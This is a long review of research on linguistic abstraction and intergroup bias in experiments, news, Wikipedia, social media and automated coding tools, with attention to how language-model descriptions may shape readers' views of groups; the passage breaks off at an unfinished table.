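Concrete wording may have more effect than abstract wording when behaviour is surprising. In a 2007 experiment by Geschke, Sassenberg and colleagues, German students read about Bruni, a 74-year-old grandmother who had completed an amateur triathlon. Those who read that she regularly worked out considered her more athletic, and more likely to do sport in future, than those who read that she was athletic. This complicates the theory that people protect their stereotypes by describing exceptions concretely, because concrete details could make an exception more convincing and so weaken the stereotype.

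Collins and Clément suspected that readers had understood "athletic" as "athletic for her age". They gave each of 133 Canadian students a translation of one of the two texts or a shorter control text, and asked them to compare Bruni with other older people and with the general population. Compared with the general population, students rated her athleticism 5.44 out of 7 after the concrete text, 5.55 after the abstract text and 4.71 after the control text. Ratings after the concrete and abstract texts did not differ reliably on any measure, although an experiment with 38 to 50 readers per text could easily miss a small effect.

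Both full texts also gave the distances Bruni had covered and her finishing time, so readers of the abstract version had plenty of facts besides the adjectives. This may be why the wording made so little difference. If so, adjectives in a model's output may have less influence when the text also reports what the person did.

Readers may also misunderstand what an abstract description implies. Siegling and colleagues point out that a speaker may describe a woman's act in concrete words because it was unusual for women, for her in particular or for her culture, and the listener often can't tell which. They had 28 students tell stories about their best friend and their romantic partner, then removed the explicit signs of gender and asked new participants to guess whether each story was about a man or a woman. A stereotypically masculine or feminine setting influenced the guesses, and the size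 of this influence depended on how abstract the language was.

### Beliefs about the group

In *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, Beukeboom argues that stereotypes are generalised impressions, and that language helps to form them in readers by generalising across individuals, situations and time. When a text calls only one migrant dishonest, the reader still has to extend that judgement to other migrants to form a belief about the group. Experiments on abstraction and group beliefs therefore test whether readers generalise from one person to the group by themselves.

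Geschke, Sassenberg and colleagues examined this in *Effects of Linguistic Abstractness in the Mass Media* (2010), using newspaper reports about migrants who had behaved badly. According to Collins, people who read more abstractly worded reports gave higher estimates of crime by migrants and showed more subtle prejudice, but not more blatant prejudice, than people who read concrete ones. The reports described only bad behaviour, so the experiment could not show whether abstract praise would have improved readers' opinions of migrants.

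Assilaméhou, Lepastourel and Testé used descriptions of both good and bad behaviour in a 2013 experiment. Collins reports that when a description was abstract, readers were more likely to attribute the behaviour to the person's group and to consider it typical of the group. The effect was stronger for descriptions that fitted the linguistic intergroup bias (LIB). Readers may have generalised most readily when the wording agreed with what they already believed, which would mean abstraction reinforces stereotypes more than it creates them.

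Collins invented a people called the Boldavians so that readers would have no earlier beliefs about them. Eighty students read what they took to be an ethnographer's notes on a day with a Boldavian named Cosmin. Both versions of the notes contained the same twelve acts, with three illustrating each of hospitality, friendliness, intrusiveness and sexism. The flattering version described the good acts abstractly and the bad ones concretely, and the unflattering version did the reverse. For example, Cosmin "is looking through one of my bags" in the flattering version and "is being snoopy" in the unflattering one. When Collins asked the students what the study was about, none mentioned the wording or suspected that the Boldavians did not exist.

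| Judgement | Scale | Flattering text | Unflattering text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting pleasant behaviour from Boldavians | 1 to 7 | 6.07 | 5.32 |
| Expecting unpleasant behaviour from Boldavians | 1 to 7 | 5.16 | 5.50 |
| Treating Cosmin as typical of Boldavians | 1 to 9 | 6.22 | 4.60 |
| General attitude towards Boldavians | 1 to 7 | 4.97 | 4.50 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for unpleasant behaviour. Collins suggests that the students were reluctant to criticise a whole people, which may also explain why readers of the unflattering text were less willing to call Cosmin typical. The flattering text described bad behaviour concretely, but its readers still expected intrusive or sexist behaviour, with a rating of 5.16, well above the middle of the scale.

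The two texts differed in praise and criticism as well as in abstraction. In the flattering version Cosmin "generously offers" to let his friend's relatives stay, and in the other he says that they can. "Generously" is abstract, but it is also praise, just as "snoopy" is criticism. Readers of the flattering text may have liked Boldavians more simply because it contained more compliments.

*Words Matter*, a study of how lawyers' language affects jurors, acknowledges a similar problem. The concrete version of the case against a company accused it of destroying documents and concealing pollution tests, while the abstract version called it "not upfront". The concrete version was more damning, so jurors may have reacted to the seriousness of the accusations rather than to how abstract the language was. A fair comparison would need abstract and concrete texts that other readers had rated as equally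 favourable and serious.

Abstract wording can also affect how people feel about their own group. *Language of Responsibility* reports two experiments in which people read about misconduct by members of their own group, in wordings that ranged from descriptive action verbs to nouns. More abstract wording produced more negative moral emotions, but the effect was slight in the first experiment.

Readers sometimes pass on a bias when they write. In *A psycholinguistic study of intergroup bias and its cultural propagation*, Schmidtke and Kuperman gave participants words that supposedly described their own group or another group, and asked them to add three more. The next set of participants received a random selection of these words, and the process continued for five generations. Positive language about people's own group spread faster than negative language about others. Abstract wording may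 not spread in the same way.

Collins cites two studies that address abstract wording more directly, but their results conflict. Gorham found in 2006 that heavy consumers of news media described a Black person in a crime story more abstractly than light consumers did. Ewell found in 2012 that reading news stories did not change implicit attitudes. Gorham compared people with different media habits, so something other than the news may explain why their descriptions differed.

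### Beliefs about the writer

An abstract description can also make its author look biased. In *When what you say about others says something about you*, Douglas and Sutton (2006) report three experiments in which readers attributed more biased attitudes and motives to describers who used relatively abstract language (such as "Lisa is aggressive") than to those who used more concrete language ("Lisa slaps Ann"). In later work by the same researchers, which Collins cites, people found describers more likeable when their wording was biased in favour of the person described.

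In *How you describe a group shows how biased you are*, Assilaméhou and Testé (2013) found that readers judged a speaker's attitude towards a group by how abstractly the speaker described the group as a whole. In a second paper that year, they found that using the LIB made a speaker seem a good group member. The same wording can therefore make a speaker seem a worse judge of other people but a more loyal group member.

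Readers can also guess from the wording which group a speaker belongs to. In *Inferring Identity From Language*, Porter and colleagues found evidence that people do this by working backwards from the linguistic intergroup bias (LIB). Abstract praise and concrete criticism suggest that the speaker and the subject belong to the same group.

Such inferences can be wrong, because writers with an explicit aim, like those in *Effects of communication goals and expectancies on language abstraction*, can convey beliefs they do not hold. A reader may wrongly attribute those beliefs to the writer but still adopt the intended view of the person described. Similarly, a language model's user may wrongly conclude that the model dislikes a group, or may suspect nothing and accept the model's description as fact.

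### Descriptions by a language model

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's descriptions affect first impressions. They ran four experiments with 782 people in total, using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They controlled the gender stereotypes in the model's descriptions by drawing on earlier research into which character traits people associate with men and with women.

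Participants' first impressions showed some gender stereotyping even without the model's input. Recommendations with stereotypical traits increased it, even when the model gave no explanation. Recommendations with counter-stereotypical traits eliminated and effectively reversed the bias, although their influence spread less well than that of stereotypical ones. Both effects also occurred when GPT-3.5 elaborated on the traits, and its explanations made the counter-stereotypical recommendations more persuasive.

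These experiments show that a model's description can change what people think of someone, regardless of what attitude, if any, the model has. But Allan and colleagues varied the traits the model named, not the level of abstraction, so their results can't show whether "she is caring" influences readers more than an account of her looking after a sick neighbour.

Conversely, none of the experiments on abstraction described above presented the text as written by AI. Their findings about the person described probably apply best to AI-written text, because Collins found that wording affected readers even when it was chosen at random. The findings about the writer may apply less well, since they depend on whether readers believe a model can have attitudes. A direct test would give people the same facts in abstract or concrete wording and tell half of each group that a model wrote the text.

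## Abstraction in news and social media written by people

Language models learn mostly from text such as news, encyclopedias and online discussions. They can pick up the LIB or the LEB from this text only if its writers show these biases. Studies of published writing give mixed results, and they are harder to interpret than the cartoon experiments because researchers can't control the behavior being described.

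### Newspapers

*Evidence of Linguistic Intergroup Bias in U.S. Print News Coverage of Immigration* (Dragojevic, Sink and Mastro, 2017) examined all print articles about immigration from Mexico that appeared in four American states over one year. It found linguistic intergroup bias (LIB), with immigrants as the out-group. Unlike the usual linguistic category model (LCM), its coding treated state verbs as no less abstract than adjectives, so its scores are not comparable with those from the experiments.

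Another analysis of American newspapers found that journalists tended to describe undocumented immigrants in abstract and unfavourable language, and white opponents of immigration in the opposite way. But the two groups get into the news for different reasons, such as an arrest at the border or a speech at a rally. The journalists were therefore describing different acts, whereas participants in the palio experiments described the same ones.

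Match reports allow a more controlled comparison, since both teams play the same game. Hunt (2011), in *The Linguistic Expectancy Bias and the American Mass Media*, analysed newspaper reports of National Football League (NFL) games between rival cities and found no systematic tendency to favour the home team. Hunt also found no linguistic bias for or against either party's candidates in reports on the 2004 presidential election. Perhaps editors and professional habits keep the bias out of such reports. The pattern in the immigration coverage may also have come more from the subject matter than from the journalists' attitudes.

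Writers also tend to use verbs more often when describing their own group than when describing others. Across 17 large collections of English text, the odds of finding a verb directly after "we" were 1.4 times the odds after "they", although in collections of film, television and soap opera dialogue, verbs were more likely directly after "they". In American online news, verbs followed "Americans" more often than they followed the names of 11 of 12 other nationalities, the exception being Canadians. Psychologists call this pattern the verb intergroup bias and interpret it as a sign that people see their own group as more capable of action.

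If writers use more verbs and fewer adjectives for their own group, in both praise and criticism, the group's raw abstraction score will be lower, but its bias index may stay the same. The searches also left out "to be" and "to have", so the results can't show how often writers described a group with an adjective, as in "they are lazy", instead of a verb.

### Online biographies

Volunteers write the biographies on Wikipedia and the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), and language models are often trained on Wikipedia. *Linguistic Bias in Collaboratively Produced Biographies* (Otterbacher, 2015) compared IMDb biographies of Black and white actors and found that contributors described white actors in more abstract and subjective language.

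*Linguistic Bias in Crowdsourced Biographies* (Otterbacher, Katakis and Agathangelou, 2018) studied the English and Greek Wikipedia biographies of 197 men and 187 women known as scientists, writers or other intellectuals, 768 texts in total. If editors expected great thinkers to be men, the linguistic expectancy bias (LEB) would predict more abstract descriptions of the men.

The researchers measured the share of adjectives and the share of subjective words, such as "greatest", which convey the writer's opinion, but did not code LCM levels. A program compiled lists of positive and negative subjective words from the biographies themselves, with separate lists for men and women in each language.

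| Part of the biography | Measure | English | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Adjectives | More for men | More for men |
| Full text | Positive words | More for women | More for men |
| Full text | Negative words | More for women | No reliable difference |
| First five sentences | Adjectives | More for men | No reliable difference |
| First five sentences | Positive words | More for women | No reliable difference |
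| First five sentences | Negative words | More for women | More for men |
| Opening sentence | At least one adjective | More often for women | No reliable difference |

Otterbacher and colleagues conclude that the English Wikipedia describes women more abstractly than men, contrary to what the theory predicts. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because in the full English texts, descriptions of men contain more adjectives and descriptions of women contain more subjective words, so the conclusion depends on the measure used.

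The results for subjective words may also result from the lengths of the word lists. The English lists for women contained 2,175 positive and 2,086 negative words, against 887 and 979 for men, while the Greek lists were longer for men. A longer list matches more words in any text. In the table's rows for positive and negative words, every reliable gender difference is in the direction of the gender with the longer list.

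The adjective count is also a loose substitute for LCM coding. In the opening sentence on Jane Austen, it would include "English" and the "major" in "major novels", neither of which describes her character. The researchers' example of the LCM's most concrete level is a sentence saying that Einstein was a professor of theoretical physics. This sentence has no action verb, and coders who include nouns would place "professor" at the most abstract level.

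A Wikipedia biography also has many authors, who may not belong to the same in-group. Romantzis, Karakasidis and colleagues (2024), in *Subjectivity, Polarity and the Aspect of Time*, therefore study how an article's average level of abstraction changes as successive contributors edit it.

### Tweets by members of Congress

Politicians' party membership is public, so their in-group is known. In *How people talk about each other*, Govindarajan, Atwell and colleagues (2022) collected 3,033 tweets from 2010 to 2021 in which one member of the US Congress mentioned another. They sampled equal numbers about members of the writer's own party and of the other party. Annotators, who did not see the names, labelled the emotions each writer expressed towards the person mentioned.

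Anger and disgust made up 1.3% of the labels for tweets about the writer's own party and 29.3% for tweets about the other party. But almost two thirds of this anger and disgust was aimed at John Boehner, Paul Ryan and Nancy Pelosi, who were Speakers of the House for most of the period. Some of the apparent hostility between the parties may therefore be hostility towards whoever was Speaker.

In *Counterfactual Probing for the Influence of Affect and Specificity on Intergroup Bias*, Govindarajan, Mahowald and colleagues (2023) used the same tweets to test a broader version of the LIB. They replaced desirability with affect, the writer's attitude towards the person mentioned. Three annotators labelled each tweet positive if the writer seemed to feel warmly about the person or approve of their actions, and negative otherwise. They replaced abstraction with specificity, the amount of detail in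 the whole tweet rather than the narrowness of a single term. A program scored specificity from 1 to 5. By analogy with the LIB, the researchers expected less detail in positive tweets about the writer's own party and in negative tweets about the other.

Tweets about the writer's own party were somewhat more positive (a correlation of 0.2) and very slightly less specific (−0.07). The researchers treat the second figure as no correlation, and it strengthened only to −0.13 when they left out tweets with middling specificity scores. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation that each feature has in common with the party relationship, which is 4% for positivity and at most 2% for specificity.

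A correlation across all tweets is a poor test of the LIB, however, because the predicted effects for praise and criticism are opposite. In a sample with equal amounts of both, they could cancel out to give a correlation of zero even if every writer was biased. About three quarters of the tweets were positive, so the effects would not cancel completely, and a weak LIB could produce a small negative correlation like the one observed. A habit of writing vaguely about colleagues, whether in praise or criticism, could also produce it.

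### Testing what a model uses by changing it

The researchers also tested whether a model that predicts the party relationship relies on affect and specificity. They used counterfactual probing, which changes the information about these two features inside the model and checks whether its answer changes. Finding the information there would not be enough, because the model may never use it.

They began with BERTweet, a language model trained on 850 million English tweets, and trained it further to judge whether a tweet was about someone from the writer's own party, with that person's name hidden. Such a model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space.

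Next, they trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether a tweet was positive or negative. The classifier found a direction in the space along which the two kinds of tweet differ. The researchers removed the information along this direction, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated the process. Each round found another direction that carried some information about affect.

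They then split each list of numbers into a part that contained information about affect and a part that didn't, and changed only the first part. Suppose a word had just two numbers, 3 and −1, and only the second contained information about affect, with negative values for negative tweets. The researchers used a strength of 4, so a push towards positive affect would change the −1 to 4 and leave the 3 alone. They did this to a random 30% of the words in each tweet, then ran the rest of the model to get its judgement. As a control, they also pushed in random directions.

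The model's answers changed as expected for affect. After 32 rounds of pushing towards positive affect, it classified almost every tweet as about the writer's own party. Pushing towards negative affect had the opposite effect, but more slowly, perhaps because most of the tweets were already positive.

The result for specificity was weaker. Pushing towards more detail had no more effect than the random control. Pushing towards less detail made the model classify every tweet as being about the writer's own party, but only after 48 rounds. The effect was also the same for positive and negative tweets, whereas the hypothesis predicted opposite effects. At most, then, the model associated vagueness with a shared party, without the interaction with praise and blame that defines the LIB.

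Govindarajan and colleagues suggest two explanations. The average specificity score was 3.49 with a standard deviation of only 0.54, so pushing towards low specificity moved the tweets away from most of the data. The procedure also damages the model. In the affect experiment, the results became erratic after about 40 rounds, before the specificity effect was complete. Damage alone can't explain why only one direction had an effect, but it makes the result hard to interpret. The measurements also differed in quality, since people judged affect while a program estimated specificity.

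Even a clear result would have shown which cues a classifier uses, and these may not be the ones that distinguish biased writers. In the 2022 study, two of the researchers guessed the party relationship for 50 tweets and scored 0.67 and 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.77, although on different tweets. The researchers had relied too much on the assumption that praise meant a shared party. One strong cue was the word "bipartisan", which members use when praising someone from the other party. This cue is unrelated to how abstractly they describe that person.

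### Football fans and the words "we" and "they"

*Do they mean 'us'?* (Govindarajan, Zang and colleagues, 2024) compares how two groups write about the same events. On Reddit, fans of each NFL team comment on games in their own forum during play. The researchers collected over 6 million comments on 569 games and matched each to a statistical model's estimate of how likely the commenter's team was to win at that moment. This estimate replaces a coder's judgement of whether the situation was desirable for the in-group.

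Researchers studied how fans refer to the two teams, which coding verbs and adjectives does not capture. "Wilson dropped the ball" and "We dropped the ball" have the same LCM score, but the first singles out one player and the second includes the whole team and its supporters. A fan can also leave the team out, as in the comment "What a conservative play call", written when the fan's team was losing.

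One of the researchers marked the references to the fan's own team, the opponent and other teams in 1,499 comments. The researchers used most of these comments to train Llama-3, a language model from Meta, to mark references the same way, and then applied it to 100,000 comments. The model scored about 0.71 against the researcher's labels. Three students scored about 0.65 on a similar measure, so the task is hard for people too. The model's accuracy did not vary with the chance of winning, which makes it less likely that its errors created the trends.

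Fans referred to anyone less often as their team's chance of winning rose. Among comments that did refer to someone, "we" became rarer and references to the opponent became more common. When the comments were grouped into 20 bands by chance of winning, a straight line accounted for 72% of the variation between bands in how often fans referred to anyone, and 61% of the variation in their use of "we". These figures describe averages over many comments and do not imply that a single fan's pronouns could predict the score.

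Govindarajan and colleagues interpret fans' greater use of "we" when losing as a protective instinct. They also offer a simpler explanation, that fans of a losing team discuss what it should do next ("If we get a stop here"), while fans of a winning team just cheer, which doesn't require a subject. Fans may therefore choose different words for matched events because they are writing for different purposes. The study did not measure LCM levels, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the LIB.

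### Differences in topic

In most collections of text, the events are not matched across groups. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Bleich, Callison and colleagues (2021) analysed 185,244 articles about Latinos in 17 American newspapers. Of the themes they examined, crime and illegal immigration had the most negative coverage. A group that appears mainly in crime reports will therefore have more negative coverage than one that appears mainly in the business pages, even if journalists treat both groups alike.

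Average abstraction can likewise differ between groups because the news about them covers different topics. Suppose that journalists describe thefts with an average abstraction score of 2.2 and political extremism with an average of 3.2, whoever is involved. If 80% of the bad news about one group concerns theft and 20% concerns extremism, the average score for that news is 0.8 × 2.2 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 2.4. For a group with the opposite mix, the average is 3.0. This gap of 0.6 is larger than those in the experiments on the LEB, although no journalist has described the same act differently for the two groups. Calculating the bias index would not remove the gap.

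Topics also differ widely in emotion on social media. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) assembled 527 million Reddit posts about race, sexuality, age, disability, body weight and skin tone in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*. Anger was the dominant emotion in 26.6% of posts about race. Posts about disability stood out for sadness and fear, possibly because many concern illness and hardship. Posts about body weight stood out for joy, possibly because many come from people encouraging one another to lose weight. The number of posts about race more than tripled in June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd.

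Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing groups within one topic or, better, within reports of the same event. The Reddit collection helps with comparisons within a topic, because its labels separate claims about a whole category ("Gay people are nice") from accounts of one person's behaviour. But topics are broad, and two thefts can differ in ways that justify different words. Hemmatian and colleagues also warn that their labels describe features of language, and that inferring attitudes from them requires separate evidence.

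### From the text to a model

A psychologist who wants to know whether journalists are biased needs to control for topic. A language model is trained to predict words and has no access to the events behind an article, so if its training text describes one group in adjectives and another in verbs, it may learn this association whether it came from prejudice or from the mix of stories. The evidence that ordinary text contains such associations is strongest for immigrants in American newspapers, and weak or contradictory for women on Wikipedia and for rival sports teams.

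Some biases may cancel out in a large collection of text. In the football forums, "we" can mean any of 32 teams, so a model trained on all the forums should not learn to favour one team. Biases against people whom most writers treat as outsiders would not cancel out, because they all point in the same direction. Reddit's users, for instance, are disproportionately young, male and American, so the site probably contains more text about old people than by them.

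Later training can also erase a pattern that a model learned from its original training text. Before the researchers trained BERTweet to judge party relationships, it completed a tweet beginning "Happy" with words like "birthday" and "anniversary". Afterwards, it suggested "sworn". This case is extreme because that training did nothing to preserve the model's ability to write. But chatbot developers also train their models further, on examples of the answers they want, and this could weaken a bias in how the models describe people, leave it intact or introduce a new one.

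## Dictionary and grammar-based coding tested against human coders

An audit of a language model may involve thousands of descriptions. To code them the way psychologists coded the cartoon experiments, two trained people would have to read every text word by word, and an expert would have to settle their disagreements. Several researchers have therefore written programs to assign LCM levels. The programs' scores agree somewhat with those of human coders, but the most direct test so far gives little reason to trust the score of any single text.

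### How the tools score a sentence

In the sentence "She pushed him down three icy stairs", a human coder would count only "pushed", because no other word describes her or what she did. The abstraction score would therefore be 1.

Seih, Beier and Pennebaker (2017), in *Development and Examination of the Linguistic Category Model*, automated the usual formula with a dictionary of 7,489 verbs. They took the verbs from the General Inquirer, a text-analysis program from the 1960s, and from a collection of about 44 million words, and had coders sort them into the three verb classes. One program counts the listed verbs in a text, and a part-of-speech tagger identifies the adjectives (level 4) and nouns (level 5). The sentence about the stairs scores (1 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3.3, because "icy" is an adjective and "stairs" is a noun.

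Johnson-Grey and colleagues (2020) designed Syntax-LCM to take more account of grammar. They coded 1,439 sentences by hand and compared the most concrete third with the most abstract third. The comparison produced 22 grammatical features that distinguish the two. For example, numbers that modify a noun were more common in concrete sentences, and the third person was more common in abstract ones. The program counts these features along with the words:

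Syntax-LCM score = (1 × [DAV + concrete features] + 2 × [IAV + verb features] + 3 × SV + 4 × [ADJ + adjective features]) / (number of words and features counted)

Syntax-LCM ignores nouns, so its scale ends at 4. In the example, "three" is a concrete feature, which gives (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.0. Counting the third person once as a verb feature would leave the score at 2.0, while counting it once as an adjective feature would raise it to 2.5. A full calculation would also need the other twenty features.

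The third tool uses concreteness ratings instead of LCM levels. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014) had online workers rate nearly 40,000 English words out of context, on a scale where 5 is the most concrete. A text's score is usually the plain average of the ratings of all its words. In "She pushed him down three icy stairs", suppose that "pushed", "three", "icy" and "stairs" have an average rating of 4.5, and "she", "him" and "down" an average of 3. The sentence then scores (4 × 4.5 + 3 × 3)/7 = 3.9.

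| Method | What it counts | Score | Meaning on its own scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coder | "pushed" | 1.0 | As concrete as possible |
| LCM dictionary | "pushed", "icy", "stairs" | 3.3 | Fairly abstract |
| Syntax-LCM, with one feature | "pushed", "icy", the number | 2.0 | Fairly concrete |
| Concreteness ratings, with invented values | All seven words | 3.9 | Fairly concrete |

### Words that do not describe a person

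The dictionary method goes wrong here because "icy" and "stairs" describe a staircase. A part-of-speech tagger identifies nouns and adjectives whatever they refer to.

The manual for *doc2concrete* (2024), a software package for measuring concreteness, contains the sentences "This is a brown rock" and "this is a vague idea", which have concreteness scores of 2.92 and 1.67. Each sentence contains one adjective and one noun, so the LCM dictionary gives both the same score, (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5 if "is" does not count. A human coder would not score either sentence, because neither is about a person.

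Names cause a similar problem. When Collins and Boyd applied the dictionary method, they counted proper nouns as nouns. "Cosmin hugged Maria in Toronto" therefore scores (1 + 5 + 5 + 5)/4 = 4.0, as much as a trait adjective on its own, while "He hugged her there" scores 1.0. The scores differ only because the first sentence uses names.

Such errors matter more when they affect some groups more than others. For example, a language model might mention age only when it describes old people. "The man waved" scores (5 + 1)/2 = 3.0 and "The elderly man waved" scores (4 + 5 + 1)/3 = 3.3, so the model would seem to describe old people more abstractly even if it reported the same acts for both groups.

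The verb list has a different weakness, because the same verb can have different functions in different sentences. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* gives the example of "run", which describes an act in "He runs to his work", a mental process in "In his mind, he runs through all the options" and a trait in "He is a person who runs from responsibility". In "The guy who runs to work was at my party", it only identifies someone. A dictionary that lists "run" at one level will code it at that level in all four sentences.

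Syntax-LCM was an attempt to deal with this lack of context. Johnson, Boghrati and colleagues (2017) found in an early report, *Measuring Abstract Mindsets through Syntax*, that the method matched hand coding better than an LCM word list or the concreteness ratings. According to Collins and Boyd, the 2020 article confirmed its advantage over the LCM dictionary in three datasets. Because Syntax-LCM leaves out nouns, it also avoids the errors with "stairs" and "Toronto", although it still counts "icy". But it can't recognise a character judgement made with a noun, such as "She is a bully".

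### Accuracy in different kinds of text

Yeomans (2021), in *A Concrete Example of Construct Construction in Natural Language*, tested nine existing measures of concreteness, including these three, on texts by 9,780 people. The texts were advice, plans for an online course, or descriptions. He compared the measures with either human ratings of how specific or actionable a text was, or the instructions that had led people to write more or less concretely.

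Longer advice tended to be more concrete, with a correlation of 0.54 between length and the benchmark. Yeomans removed the effect of length before testing the tools on advice and descriptions. He also reversed the LCM scores, so a positive correlation means agreement with the benchmark.

| Tool | Descriptions (1,319 texts) | Advice (3,289 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| LCM dictionary | 0.264 | −0.034 |
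| Syntax-LCM | 0.181 | 0.002 |
| Concreteness ratings | 0.131 | 0.155 |

Both LCM tools agreed with the benchmark for descriptions but not for advice. In the descriptions, the word classes roughly followed the order the LCM predicts, but Yeomans found no published version of the LCM scale that fitted the advice, so changing the weights would not have helped. For the plans, the LCM dictionary tended to give higher abstraction scores to texts that people had rated as more specific. The concreteness ratings gave weaker results for descriptions but worked to some extent everywhere.

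Collins and Boyd reply that this was not a fair test of LCM tools, because the benchmarks did not use the LCM. Their objection seems reasonable, since "Cut the second paragraph" is specific and actionable advice but does not describe anyone's character, so there is no reason to expect an LCM score to reflect its quality. Collins and Boyd conclude that LCM tools are best suited to descriptions of behaviour.

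The same objection also weakens the favourable result. The people who wrote the "descriptions" explained how or why they had done things during their working day, reacted to unpleasant words or defined emotions. None of these tasks required describing another person's behaviour. Better evidence for the LCM comes from a set of texts that Yeomans classed as advice, in which teachers wrote to parents about their children. The LCM performed best on these texts, perhaps because they were about people.

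The scores from the two LCM tools also correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.352 on average, so they shared about 12% of their variance. Researchers using different tools could therefore reach different conclusions about the same texts.

### Automating the whole bias index

To calculate a bias index, a program must also separate desirable from undesirable content. Collins and Boyd combined the two steps in a method called autoLIB, which they describe as the first published attempt to automate LIB detection.

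The dictionary and grammar-based coding was tested on texts from an experiment with the same design as the one about the Boldavians. After reading a flattering or unflattering account of a man, participants described him and the events for friends who were about to visit his country. In a pilot study, people had judged the abstract and concrete descriptions equally desirable or undesirable. This partly answers the worry that a word like "snoopy" is simply harsher than an account of someone looking through a bag.

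Of the 80 participants, three did not answer the question and one realised that the people did not exist, which left 76 texts. Two coders, who did not know the purpose of the study or which account each writer had read, picked out the relevant statements, labelled each as positive or negative, and gave it an abstraction level from 1 to 5. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.910 for the positive or negative label and a weighted kappa of 0.855 for abstraction. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and weighted kappa gives less weight to disagreements between neighbouring levels than to those between distant ones. An expert settled nearly all the remaining disagreements.

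Each automated version, or pipeline, had four steps:

1. Split the text into sentences, using one of two methods.
2. Label each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, using one of two sentiment tools.
3. Calculate each sentence's abstraction score, using the LCM dictionary or Syntax-LCM.
4. Subtract the mean score of the negative sentences from that of the positive ones, ignoring neutral sentences.

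Two options at each of the first three steps gave eight pipelines. One of the sentiment tools, VADER, was designed for social media and adds up the positive and negative words in a sentence. The other, part of Stanford University's CoreNLP software, also accounts for context, such as negations and words like "but".

### How good the approximation is

This table shows how closely each pipeline's index matched the hand-coded one. Each cell has two figures, one for each way of splitting sentences.

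| Sentiment tool | Abstraction tool | Correlation with hand-coded index | Shared variance | Mean index (hand-coded: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | LCM dictionary | 0.446, 0.443 | 20% | 1.99, 1.98 |
| VADER | Syntax-LCM | 0.457, 0.460 | 21% | 1.28, 1.30 |
| CoreNLP | LCM dictionary | 0.391, 0.388 | 15% | −0.54, −0.57 |
| CoreNLP | Syntax-LCM | 0.358, 0.354 | 13% | −0.33, −0.37 |

Collins and Boyd call all eight sets of scores a good approximation of the hand coding. They cite guidelines that count a correlation above about 0.3 as strong in psychological research. But these guidelines mainly concern relationships between different things, such as a personality trait and a behaviour. The scores and the hand coding are supposed to measure the same property of the same text, so the standard should be higher.

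The squared correlations show that the best pipeline shares only 21% of its variance with the hand-coded index, and the weakest shares 13%. Guessing the average hand-coded index for every text gives a typical error of 1.89, the index's standard deviation. Predicting the index from the best pipeline reduces this error only to 1.89 × √(1 − 0.46²) = 1.68. If both indices were normally distributed, the pipelines would correctly pick the more positively biased of two texts 61% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

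Errors by the human coders can explain only part of the mismatch. If the hand-coded index had a reliability of 0.855, the same as the coders' agreement on abstraction, correcting for it would raise the best correlation to about 0.50. The index may be less reliable than that, since each text had only three or four sentences and the index subtracts one small average from another. The sample is also too small to rank the pipelines. The 95% confidence interval for the highest correlation runs from about 0.26 to 0.62, which includes all the other correlations.

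The pipelines still detect something real, since every correlation is well above what chance would produce in 76 texts. Averages over many texts could therefore be informative even when individual scores are unreliable, but only if the errors are similar for the groups compared. The mean indices in the table show that the errors can be large and systematic. On average, the coders' scores showed a slight positive bias, while the VADER pipelines' scores showed a large positive bias and the CoreNLP pipelines' scores a negative one.

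### Why the sentiment tool mattered most

The pipelines' results depended more on the choice of sentiment tool than on the choice of abstraction tool or sentence-splitting method. According to Collins and Boyd, this is because parts of speech follow fairly definite rules, while judging whether a sentence is favourable requires interpreting its meaning, so the results of two sentiment tools can differ more.

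Another reason is probably how the index handles missing content. The stated range of −5 to 5 and the hand-coded maximum of 4.30 already suggested that a text with no positive or no negative content received a zero for the missing side. The Syntax-LCM figures also suggest this. Its scale runs from 1 to 4, so without zeros the greatest possible difference is 3, but Collins and Boyd give a range of −4 to 4 and report values up to 3.25.

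The averages also suggest that texts with no detected negative sentences were scored as zero. After the flattering account, the mean abstraction of negative sentences in one of the VADER pipelines was 0.63, although a sentence with a counted word scores at least 1. In the matching pipeline with the LCM dictionary, the mean was 1.06 for negative sentences and 3.53 for positive ones. If the negative sentences that VADER found were about as abstract as the positive ones, then only about 30% of these texts (1.06/3.53) contained any, and the other 70% would have received a zero.

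If a text's positive content averages 3.4 for abstraction and its only critical sentence scores 3.0, the index is 0.4. If a different abstraction tool scores the critical sentence at 2.5, the index rises to 0.9. But if the sentiment tool labels that sentence neutral, the negative score becomes zero and the index rises from 0.4 to 3.4, an increase six times as large.

The hand-coded index also appears to include zeros, so part of its correlation with the pipelines may come from recognising one-sided texts, which requires no measure of abstraction. Collins and Boyd report correlations only for the finished index, so we can't tell how well the abstraction tools alone matched the coders. They mention in a footnote that Brysbaert's concreteness ratings gave a similar pattern of results. If a tool that measures something different works about as well as the LCM tools, the abstraction step probably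 contributes little.

Sentiment tools may also miss sentences that matter for the LIB. "He is looking through one of my bags" describes bad behaviour concretely but contains no obviously negative word, so VADER may treat it as neutral, whereas "He is snoopy" contains a word that a sentiment list might include. The sentences classified as negative would then be more abstract than the writer's criticism as a whole. A human coder avoids this problem by judging the act itself.

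Both tools give each sentence a single label, which causes further errors when a sentence mixes praise and criticism. In "He is generous but he went through my bag", both parts would get the same label. The sentences in these texts averaged about 16 words, which is long enough to contain both praise and criticism.

### Which pipelines recovered the original result

The hand coding had shown that people described good behaviour more abstractly than bad behaviour after reading the flattering account, and did slightly the opposite, though not reliably, after reading the unflattering one. This is a statistical interaction, because the effect of whether the behaviour was good or bad depended on which account the writer had read.

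The table gives the average index after each account, calculated from the mean abstraction scores that Collins and Boyd report for one of the two ways of splitting sentences. The last column shows how likely chance alone would be to produce an interaction at least this large.

| Coding | After flattering account | After unflattering account | Difference | p-value for the interaction |
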